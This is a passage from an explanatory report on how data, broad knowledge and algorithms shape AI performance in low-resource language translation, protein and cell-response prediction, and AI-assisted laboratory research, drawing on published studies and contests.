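All four models came out within a year of each other, and the newer ones improved most in the languages where their predecessors were weakest. The amount of Fijian on the web can't have grown much in that time, so better learning or broader knowledge may explain the gain. But Anthropic and OpenAI may also have bought or generated Fijian text. Comparisons between languages are less reliable. GPT-5.5 scored higher in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan (0.78), than in Tagalog (0.73), which has far more text online.

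Writing in a small language is especially hard for models. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains why. A model that recognises the main words of a Fijian sentence can build a sensible English sentence around them, because it knows English well. To translate into Fijian, it has to get the Fijian grammar right, and knowing English is little help with that. In *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested models on translating the Bible from English into 1,560 languages. Many models could interpret a language but often produced text that bore no resemblance to the correct translation.

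### One grammar book

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a test that uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and almost no text on the web. The prompt contains a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025). The model has to translate new sentences.

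For example, *bal se sor=at na* means "the dog ate the fish". The word list gives *bal* as "dog" and *sor* as "fish". In the grammar, the ending *at* marks the object and *se* means roughly "already". A model with only the word list would have to guess which animal ate the other.

Tanzer and colleagues graded translations with chrF, a score out of 100 that compares short runs of letters with those in a correct translation. The best models scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

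*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person may have learned from them during the test. Aycock and colleagues also separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scores are not comparable with Tanzer's because their measure, chrF++, also takes word order into account.

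| What the prompt included | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book's text, but they alone produced about 85% of the whole book's gain in translation into Kalamang and all of its gain into English. The explanations alone produced 50% and 68% of those gains, respectively. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two parts overlap. The explanations help on their own but add little once a model has the examples.

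Aycock and colleagues attribute even that small gain to vocabulary, because scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt. This can't fully rule out a benefit from the explanations, since adding them also adds words. In translation into Guarani, a language in which Gemini already had some ability, the book lowered the model's score from 26.6 to 22.2.

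The researchers also trained a much smaller translation model, with 1.3 billion parameters, using only roughly 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. Training took an hour on one GPU. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. For translation into Kalamang, having example sentences therefore mattered more than Gemini's much broader training.

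### Invented languages and better training

Researchers still use MTOB, often to compare ways of training smaller models, as in *SIEVE* (2026). A high score from one of the newest models would be hard to interpret, because the Kalamang grammar has been online since 2022 and the model may have trained on it.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented pairs of languages. The prompt lists every word and every rule, such as one that moves the verb to the end of the sentence. A translation counts only if it is exactly right. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached several thousand rules, about the size needed to model a human language, and also fell on sentences of more than 20 words. The most common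 errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up, and leaving one untranslated.

GPT-5 had all the facts it needed about the languages, so missing facts can't explain its errors, which fits the algorithm claim. Earlier experience seems to matter too. The words were equally new in every script, yet GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer model that could run code might avoid many of these errors by looking up each word with a program.

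Petty and colleagues also found that overlap-based measures, including chrF++, made the translations look much better than they were. Scores on Kalamang may similarly overstate translation quality.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested whether training could improve how models use such materials. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven languages and four varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language. The prompts included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. They trained one copy to imitate correct translations and another with reinforcement learning, in which the model tried several translations and received a higher reward for those closer to the correct one.

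The researchers then tested both copies on Kalamang, Wolof and three other languages not used in this training. The original model averaged 18 out of 100. The copy trained by imitation fell to 9, while the one trained by reinforcement learning rose to 27.

Both copies trained on the same examples and prompts, so the difference came from the method. This is unusually direct support for the algorithm claim, though the size of the gain is uncertain because chrF was both the training reward and the measure in the final test. The copy trained by reinforcement learning still depended on the materials, averaging only 12 without them.

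Šnajdr and colleagues confirmed that grammar passages help less than example sentences or a dictionary. Training and testing without the grammar passages lowered the score for translation into Kalamang from 34.6 to 33.2. Leaving out the example sentences lowered it to 27.3, and leaving out the dictionary lowered it to 26.3.

### What success from a book would show

If a model could translate Kalamang as well as the person who used the same materials, it would not need billions of words of Kalamang text in its training. That would refute a strict form of the domain-data claim. The model would still depend on knowledge of Kalamang, because the few hundred pages of grammar it used condense a linguist's work with Kalamang speakers.

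As with direct control of robots, success would not show whether the ability came from broad knowledge or a better algorithm. A model trained on grammars of hundreds of other languages already has information about what an object ending does. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same method to train models with and without text about linguistics, then give each model the Kalamang book.

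It also wouldn't settle how much of a language a model can learn from a book. Translating short sentences is much easier than holding a conversation or telling a joke, and the Kalamang word list has only about 3,800 entries.

### Translated and generated text

Developers can also use existing models to produce more training text, commonly through back-translation. To train a model to translate into Kalamang, a developer takes real Kalamang sentences, has a model translate them into English, and trains on the resulting pairs. Because the Kalamang sentences are real, any errors are in the English.

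Errors in synthetic text can still make a translation model worse. When Aycock and colleagues applied one round of back-translation to their small translation model, its score for translating into Kalamang fell from 34.2 to 32.0. They think the model's translations were too poor to learn from. Its score for translating into English rose from 28.6 to 31.6, probably because it already wrote English well. Adding 400 real sentence pairs instead improved both scores, to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

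Synthetic text can also cover subjects that are rare in a language's existing text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes how open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, were trained further for African languages on 26 billion tokens in 20 languages. It reports that the mix of data affected the results most, and that adding maths, code and machine-translated text consistently improved them. Maths and code are not African-language data, so their part of the gain supports the broad-knowledge claim. However, a model that learns Yoruba from machine translations also learns the translator's mistakes and English phrasing.

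*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that the AfriqueLLM models did worse as language tutors than the models they were built from, which seems to contradict these results. The paper suggests that the code, maths and synthetic text may be to blame, or that teaching English speakers was too different from the training. A simpler explanation is that the AfriqueLLM models were not trained to follow instructions, which a tutor must do. The result is therefore weak evidence against synthetic text.

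Meta combined back-translation with newly written text and sentence pairs found on the web. Alastruey and colleagues report that their models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, translated at least as well as a general model with 70 billion. By their count, the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well rose from about 200 to over 400. They also describe understanding as close to solved for all 1,600 languages they evaluated, which is hard to reconcile with that count. The small models' success supports the domain-data claim, but their training was also specialised for translation, so data alone may not explain it.

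### What one language is worth in another

A language with little text can also benefit from text in other languages. Researchers have tried to measure this benefit with scaling laws for multilingual training. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that, with model size and total data fixed, a model's prediction error in a family of languages falls as a power of that family's share of the training data. The exponent stays the same for larger models and datasets, so developers can use small models to help choose the mix of languages for a large one.

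*ATLAS* (2025) gives other languages their own weights. Leaving aside its adjustment for repeated text, it counts the data for a language as

*D*ₑ = *D*₀ + *τ*₁*D*₁ + *τ*₂*D*₂ + …

where *D*₀ is the amount of text in that language, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the amounts in others. Each weight *τ* is the value of one token of another language, measured in tokens of the target language. *D*ₑ is the total amount of data after this conversion, so the terms after *D*₀ are effective data.

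Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of text, and the model also trains on 100 billion tokens of English with a weight of 0.02 and 5 billion tokens of a related language with a weight of 0.2. English then adds the equivalent of 2 billion tokens and the related language adds 1 billion, for a total of 4 billion. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28, quadrupling the data lowers the part of the loss due to limited data by about a third.

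The adjustment for repetition matters most for languages with little text. A developer who runs out of Wolof text can train on the same pages several times, but each repeat adds less than new text would.

These formulas are least certain for languages with little text, where they would be most useful. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which predicts error from the total transfer between languages, reports fits for English, French, German and Korean, all of which have plenty of text, with models of up to 1.46 billion parameters. A weight based on prediction error also doesn't show which kind of knowledge transfers, and facts may transfer much less well than reasoning.

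### Text in too many pieces

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can put a language at a disadvantage before a model starts learning. Developers usually give frequent strings of letters their own tokens, so common English words stay whole while words in rarer languages break into fragments.

*The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. With o200k, the tokeniser for GPT-5, Swahili needs 1.5 times as many as English, Yoruba 1.9 times and Amharic 7.4 times. A prompt limit that fits a 300-page English book would fit only about 40 pages of its Amharic translation. With Gemma 4's tokeniser, Amharic needs only 2.5 times as many tokens as English. Much of the penalty therefore depends on the tokeniser, and developers could reduce it without collecting more Amharic text to train the model.

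It is less clear how much the splitting lowers performance. Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic, yet every model listed above scored higher on *M-GATE* in Tigrinya than in Quechua, which uses Latin letters. The comparison is rough because scores also vary by language for other reasons. Training two copies of a model on the same text with different tokenisers would measure the effect directly.

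### Flawed tests and little investment

Some apparent gaps in performance come from the tests. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate its questions into 19 Indian languages, then tested that model alongside others. A mistranslated legal term could make a question impossible to answer, and GPT-5.4 Mini might handle its own wording better than other models do. Automatic scoring also adds error. *AfriqueLLM* replaced the translation metric chrF++ with one that agrees better with human judgements for African languages.

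A model that is unfamiliar with a test's instructions can also appear not to know the language. *AfriSUD* (2026) asked models to label each word's part of speech. With five examples in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 81.0% in Xhosa, and from 80.2% to 86.7% on average across nine languages. The examples probably showed the model how to label words for this test, since five are too few to teach it Xhosa.

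Translating a test into English can help separate reading from other skills. In *IrokoBench* (2024), larger models trained mostly on English scored higher when African-language questions were machine-translated into English. Those models could evidently answer some questions that they could not read well enough in the original.

Many languages have no test, which gives developers less reason to fix models' weaknesses in them. *Nsanku* (2026) evaluates translation in 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had no earlier systematic evaluation. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues found in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2026) that the models they reviewed supported only 41 of Africa's roughly 2,000 low-resource languages. Anthropic first included the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages in its evaluations in February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

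Low investment and scarce text are hard to separate, because companies that care about a language can pay people to write in it. Government policy also affects the supply of text. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues trace part of the shortage of text in African languages to policies that favoured foreign languages.

Some of the missing knowledge may never have been written down. MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* notes that many African languages are mainly spoken, and that people who can read often learned in English or French. Recordings of ordinary conversation in those languages could supply words and expressions that web text doesn't contain.

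## Predicting experiments where measurements are scarce

In experimental science, the scarce examples are measurements. Models predict protein shapes far better than they predict cell responses, even though the datasets of cell responses are larger. Experiments that vary the data or the method help explain why.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that progress was slow until 2016 and that programs still could not predict the shapes of difficult proteins. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won with a combined score of 244.0, while the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory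 Receptors in Vertebrates*.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which learned from structures that laboratories had solved over decades. For each protein it also received an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins from many species, position by position. Sequences are much cheaper to obtain than structures, and they carry indirect information about shape. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over evolution. If positions 20 and 85 change together, a program can infer that they are probably close, even if nobody has solved a structure in that family.

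The network's design added some knowledge of geometry. One part, the Evoformer, combines the alignment with estimates of how pairs of amino acids are arranged. Another part turns the result into three-dimensional positions, which the network then refines by running again on its own output. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* points out that the design also treats a rotated protein as the same protein, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples.

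### Training on a fraction of the structures

Ahdritz and colleagues tested how much the number of solved structures mattered. They built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that anyone can retrain. Trained on the full data, it scored 73.8 out of 100 on proteins from a later CASP contest, and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. (The two are not fully independent, because OpenFold's training included 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.)

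The team then trained new copies on small samples of the solved structures. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the total, the model's accuracy early in training was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 with the full set. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on tens of thousands of structures, scored about 0.62 in the 2018 contest, which used different test proteins.

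Thirteen times as many structures therefore added only 0.02, which counts against the domain-data claim. The comparison with the first AlphaFold supports the algorithm claim, since a better method apparently made up for most of the missing structures. However, every copy still received alignments, and Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. Knowledge still mattered, but much of it came from sequences. A single structure also contains many examples, because a chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs and the network can learn from the distance within each pair.

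### Where protein models still struggle

Some proteins have more than one shape. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's network without the alternative shapes to test whether it could predict shapes it had not seen. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, the retrained network, CFold, predicted 57% of them correctly. CFold consistently failed on proteins that refold part of their chain into a very different structure. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) attributes some of AlphaFold 2's successes with such proteins to structures it had trained on. Solved structures therefore matter more for these proteins than OpenFold's results suggest.

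Later systems relied less on AlphaFold 2's specialized design. Apple's SimpleFold has a simpler network and uses no alignments. But Apple trained it on about 9 million structures, mostly predictions from earlier models, so it may have learned indirectly from the alignments those models used.

Protein language models learn from sequences alone by predicting hidden amino acids. They can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, because they should assign a damaging change a low probability. Making them larger has not always improved these estimates. ProteinGym, a benchmark built from more than 200 sets of mutation experiments, compares predicted and measured effects by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering. In the ESM-2 family, the 650-million-parameter model scores about 0.41 and the 15-billion-parameter model about 0.40. GEMME, an older method that uses sequence alignments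 and no neural network, scores about 0.45.

One possible reason for ESM-2's plateau is that a larger model gets better at predicting which amino acids evolution left in place, which is only partly related to what a mutation does in an experiment. ESM-2 dates from 2022, so its plateau doesn't show that newer model families will stop improving at the same size.

### Predicting a cell's response

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so counting RNA molecules shows how active each gene is. In Perturb-seq, researchers raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and then count the RNA from thousands of genes in each cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in every type of cell.

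*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models pretrained on RNA measurements from large numbers of cells. The main dataset recorded the effects of raising the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the effects for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects for the other 62.

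The simplest baseline predicted no change. Another added the effects of the two genes:

*ŷ* = *y*ₐ + *y*ᵦ − *y*₀

Here *y*₀ is a gene's activity in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are its activity after each single change. If a gene has a level of 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after the first change and 5.5 after the second, the baseline predicts 6.5 after both. The error was the distance between predicted and measured activity across the 1,000 most active genes:

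error = √Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)²

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs. The models were also no better than the no-change baseline at finding gene pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their individual effects. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted nearly the same activity whichever genes had been altered.

Another test used genes that the models had never seen altered. The models did not consistently beat the average response in the training data, or a linear model that described each gene with a short list of numbers. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tried different sources for the numbers in the linear model. Numbers from foundation models pretrained on ordinary cells helped only a little more than random ones. Numbers from experiments that altered genes in a different cell line gave the best predictions.

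This is good evidence that the right knowledge was missing, because the method stayed the same. Millions of measurements of undisturbed cells evidently help little in predicting what an intervention will do, while data on interventions in other cells help a good deal. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

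### Are the scores at fault?

Critics reply that such tests can give the average response a good score even though it contains no information about the particular gene that was altered. Most genes barely change after an intervention, so predicting the average gives a small error. Many interventions also cause the same general response, and *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) explains that this can inflate correlation scores. Miller and colleagues argued in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026 that deep-learning models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics, which are chosen to separate informative predictions from uninformative ones. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, says "the jury is still out".

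*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three baselines, on several measures. The ranking changed with the measure, as the critics would expect. But measures that focus on specific effects also exposed serious weaknesses. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, every model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with the measured changes but identified only about 17 of the 50 most affected genes. For pairs of genes that had appeared in training separately but not together, every model found fewer than 10 of the 50. Better measures may therefore favour deep learning over an average without showing that its predictions are good enough to replace an experiment.

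Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* reports further progress with a model trained on over 564 million cell states. It reports that the model captured nearly 50% more signal than a simple average and beat the average in all 32 evaluations. The model is a sixth the size of its predecessor, so size can't explain the improvement. Its developers gave each human gene its own token and trained the model to predict how a response differs from the average. They did not separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the data.

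The model also picked drugs that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to recognise, and several worked in the laboratory. The announcement doesn't report how many failed, or how many of a biologist's picks would have worked.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest, modelled on CASP, in predicting how cells respond to changes. In 2025, entrants saw how a line of human stem cells responded to reducing the activity of some genes, and had to predict the effects of doing the same to other genes in those cells. They could also train on large public datasets such as Tahoe-100M, although the drugs it covers often affect more than one gene.

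Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) concludes that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines on every measure. Almost all had a higher average error than the baseline. The winning team, from BioMap, combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Some teams found that exaggerating their predictions raised one of the scores. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a type of regression from 1970 that led the contest for a while and finished 15th. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

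The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants saw only untreated cells from the test lines and had to predict how those cells would respond to treatment. The final test covered 300 genes in three cell lines. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the November results and the leading teams' methods.

| Team | Score | Data | Method |
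|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas, covering over 200 cell lines | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments |
| FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets | Separate modules, no pretrained model |
| Xaira | 0.3263 | Its own and outside data, over 37 million cells | Foundation model combined with measured responses |

Earlier experiments had measured at least 277 of the 300 genes in other cell lines. The leading teams started from those measured responses and adjusted them to the new cells. Even Xaira did not rely only on its foundation model.

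Illumina's lead fits the domain-data claim, but Illumina (2026) credits a new algorithm, CellularAI, as well as its atlas. Since the company released an open-source version of CellularAI, other researchers could run it on FlowState's public datasets. If the score stayed near 0.44, the algorithm would explain most of the lead, and if it fell to about 0.33, the atlas would. Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu* (2026) reports that FlowState was a team of two, including a fourth-year pharmacy student. Its result shows that careful use of public data can match at least one company's private collection. The teams in second through seventh place scored within 0.02 of each other, so their exact order means little.

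All the leading models had trouble predicting what was specific to each cell line. When the same gene was altered in different lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models in the validation round predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted too many effects. An intervention typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly in that round, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. DeepTech深科技 reports that David Burke, an adviser to Arc, thinks current models add little to what a measurement from another cell line provides.

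### Why more measurements may not be enough

A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so AlphaFold 2's input contains most of the information needed to predict that shape. A gene's effect, however, depends on the cell, and RNA counts from untreated cells may not reveal why one cell will respond differently from another. Protein models have a similar weakness with fold-switching proteins, whose shape can depend on conditions that the sequence doesn't specify.

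Cell measurements are also noisy. Many methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, so a gene can look inactive when it isn't. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025), in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, discarded some of the counted molecules from existing datasets and measured how much less the models learned. Their results fit

*I* = *M* − ½ log₂[(*r* + 1)/(*r* + 2^(−2*M*))]

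*I* is the information, in bits, that the model's summary of a cell contains about a hidden fact, such as the age of the embryo the cell came from. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *M* is the highest *I* the model could reach with noiseless measurements and the same number of cells. *r* is the signal-to-noise ratio divided by a reference level for that model, and it is proportional to the number of molecules counted per cell.

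If *M* is 2 bits and *r* is 0.25, the model captures 1 bit. Counting four times as many molecules per cell raises *r* to 1 and the information captured to 1.54 bits. Another fourfold increase raises it to only 1.85 bits. When Gowri and colleagues added more cells without improving the measurements, performance approached a ceiling. Protein sequence models were much less sensitive to the errors typical of modern sequencing.

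This is a data quality problem that a larger dataset of the same kind may not fix. It probably explains less of the failure to predict average responses, though, because averaging over hundreds of cells removes much of the random noise.

Averaging can't remove differences between laboratories. Mao and colleagues combined several experiments on the same leukaemia cell line to predict the results of another study. When they pooled the data directly, models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall 57.4% of the time. First adjusting the data against each study's untreated cells raised this to between 61.4% and 63.0% with the same cells and models. Adding one further dataset improved all six reported measures, but adding another from the same original study worsened all six, so a developer who collected all the available data could end up with a worse model.

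Cells also lack an obvious equivalent of the alignments that helped AlphaFold 2, but other kinds of measurement may supply some of the missing information. *Beyond the Transcriptome* (2026) adds data on which stretches of a cell's DNA are open, and therefore easier to activate. For all 18 altered genes tested, the model predicted better with each cell's own DNA data than with data shuffled between cells. The average correlation between predicted and measured responses was still only 0.21.

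An experiment like OpenFold's could show which measurements are worth collecting. Researchers could train the same model on different subsets of Illumina's atlas, varying the number of cell lines separately from the number of cells in each. If extra lines helped much more than extra cells per line, the result would resemble Lin and colleagues' finding that a robot learns more from new places than from repeated demonstrations in the same place.

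## Language models in the laboratory

A protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, leaves out much of what makes the experiment work. An experienced biologist can tell under a microscope whether cells are healthy and knows how gently to handle them. Such skills are called tacit knowledge. Language models learn mostly from text, so they should be weak at this part of science unless broad training can make up for a lack of bench experience.

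*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine probe across it. Models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do the laboratory work well.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The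 researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices misuse biology, so the tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless.

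The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

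Tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than the researchers expected. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video conveys some of what protocols leave out. The models did worse on a DNA assembly task, often supplying wrong sequences and recommending wrong materials. People can write down the right answers, so these errors came from missing textbook knowledge or poor reasoning.

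The trial measured how much the models helped beginners, not how much knowledge the models contained. To benefit from a model, a beginner has to ask the right question, notice a bad answer and carry out a good one. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image to one, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

The study also provides little evidence about current models. For most of its eight weeks, the best models available were of the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable. A repeat with newer models would need many more participants, or tasks that more beginners can finish, to measure the benefit precisely.

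### Letting the model choose the experiments

Researchers can test a model without a beginner by having it propose experiments for scientists or robots to carry out. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed ways to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting the result into bacteria. OpenAI ran the study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. Scientists tested the proposals and gave GPT-5 the results, but did not guide its choices. GPT-5 made 8 to 10 proposals in each of five rounds for the joining step, and 13 in a single round for getting the DNA into bacteria.

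The final method produced 79 times as many correct clones as the baseline, a standard protocol that used a commercial kit. The collaborators measured this themselves, in three repeats. Most of the gain came from the second step, which improved 36-fold in a single round, without any feedback to GPT-5. The joining step improved 2.6-fold over five rounds. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 could propose a change worth trying than that it learned from experiments.

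The 36-fold gain came from a simple change that biologists usually avoid because they consider the cells too fragile. Following the usual practice would have ruled out the best idea here. OpenAI says a similar approach already existed, so GPT-5 may have adapted something it had read. No human designers had the same 13 attempts, so we can't tell whether a good biologist would have found the improvement too.

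OpenAI's next trial used far more experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper mixture for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Over six rounds in six months, the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 in a published study. Ginkgo took the $698 figure from that study instead of measuring it, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the saving.

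Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that GPT-5 doesn't deserve all the credit. After three rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved two of the main ingredients, the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the study that had set the $698 record. Performance jumped after these changes, and nobody can tell which one was responsible. The DNA and extract had made up over 90% of the baseline's cost, and the laboratory's standard recipe used less of both. GPT-5's main contribution was finding mixtures that still gave a high yield.

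Broad reading did help GPT-5, which suggested several of the ingredients important to the earlier study's success before it saw that study. But with 36,000 mixtures to test, an ordinary search program might also have beaten the record, and the trial didn't include one for comparison. The result may also be narrow. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made clearly visible amounts of six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the gain still has to be shown for other proteins and systems.

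### Trials with a better comparison

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) includes the kind of control that OpenAI's trials lacked, though it used 36 existing sets of laboratory measurements rather than new experiments. Claude Opus 5 managed a search with a limited budget of measurements. The search's score for recovering the best candidates was 0.391 with Opus 5's changes and 0.349 without them. A fixed rule with no language model scored 0.384, so most of the improvement didn't require one.

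Opus 5 also slightly lowered the accuracy of the search program's predictions, from 0.603 to 0.590, but in a second, harder test it raised accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.46. A language model may therefore be most useful when the measurements give little information about the cases it has to predict, which would fit the broad-knowledge claim.

In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and Anthropic compared its work with that of human designers. For one target, SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* reports that Claude's best design and the winner of an earlier open competition were tested on the same instrument under the same conditions. Claude's design bound more tightly, at 3.9 nanomolar compared with 45 for the earlier winner.

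This baseline is fairer than Ginkgo's because both designs were measured side by side. It still isn't a control group, since the earlier competitors may have had much less computing power. One of Claude's set-ups allowed up to 12,500 hours on high-end GPUs. Claude also used specialised protein-design programs, so training on general text can't fully explain its success. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but that the findings are Anthropic's own and have not been peer reviewed.

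### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for genes that encode reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and the system's function is still unknown.

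Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had also shared unpublished drafts and findings about it with Claude. Mestre suspects this material helped train later versions of the model but says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

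Mestre's claim to have been first looks fairly strong, because the New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and another scientist confirmed having discussed the system with him for years. This evidence doesn't show whether Claude depended on that research, because two groups searching the same public DNA can find the same pattern independently.

Claude could also have learned about the enzymes without seeing anyone's conversations. A company Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023, and such applications normally become public after 18 months. But the application may not mention the repeated sequences, which Anthropic presents as the new part of its finding.

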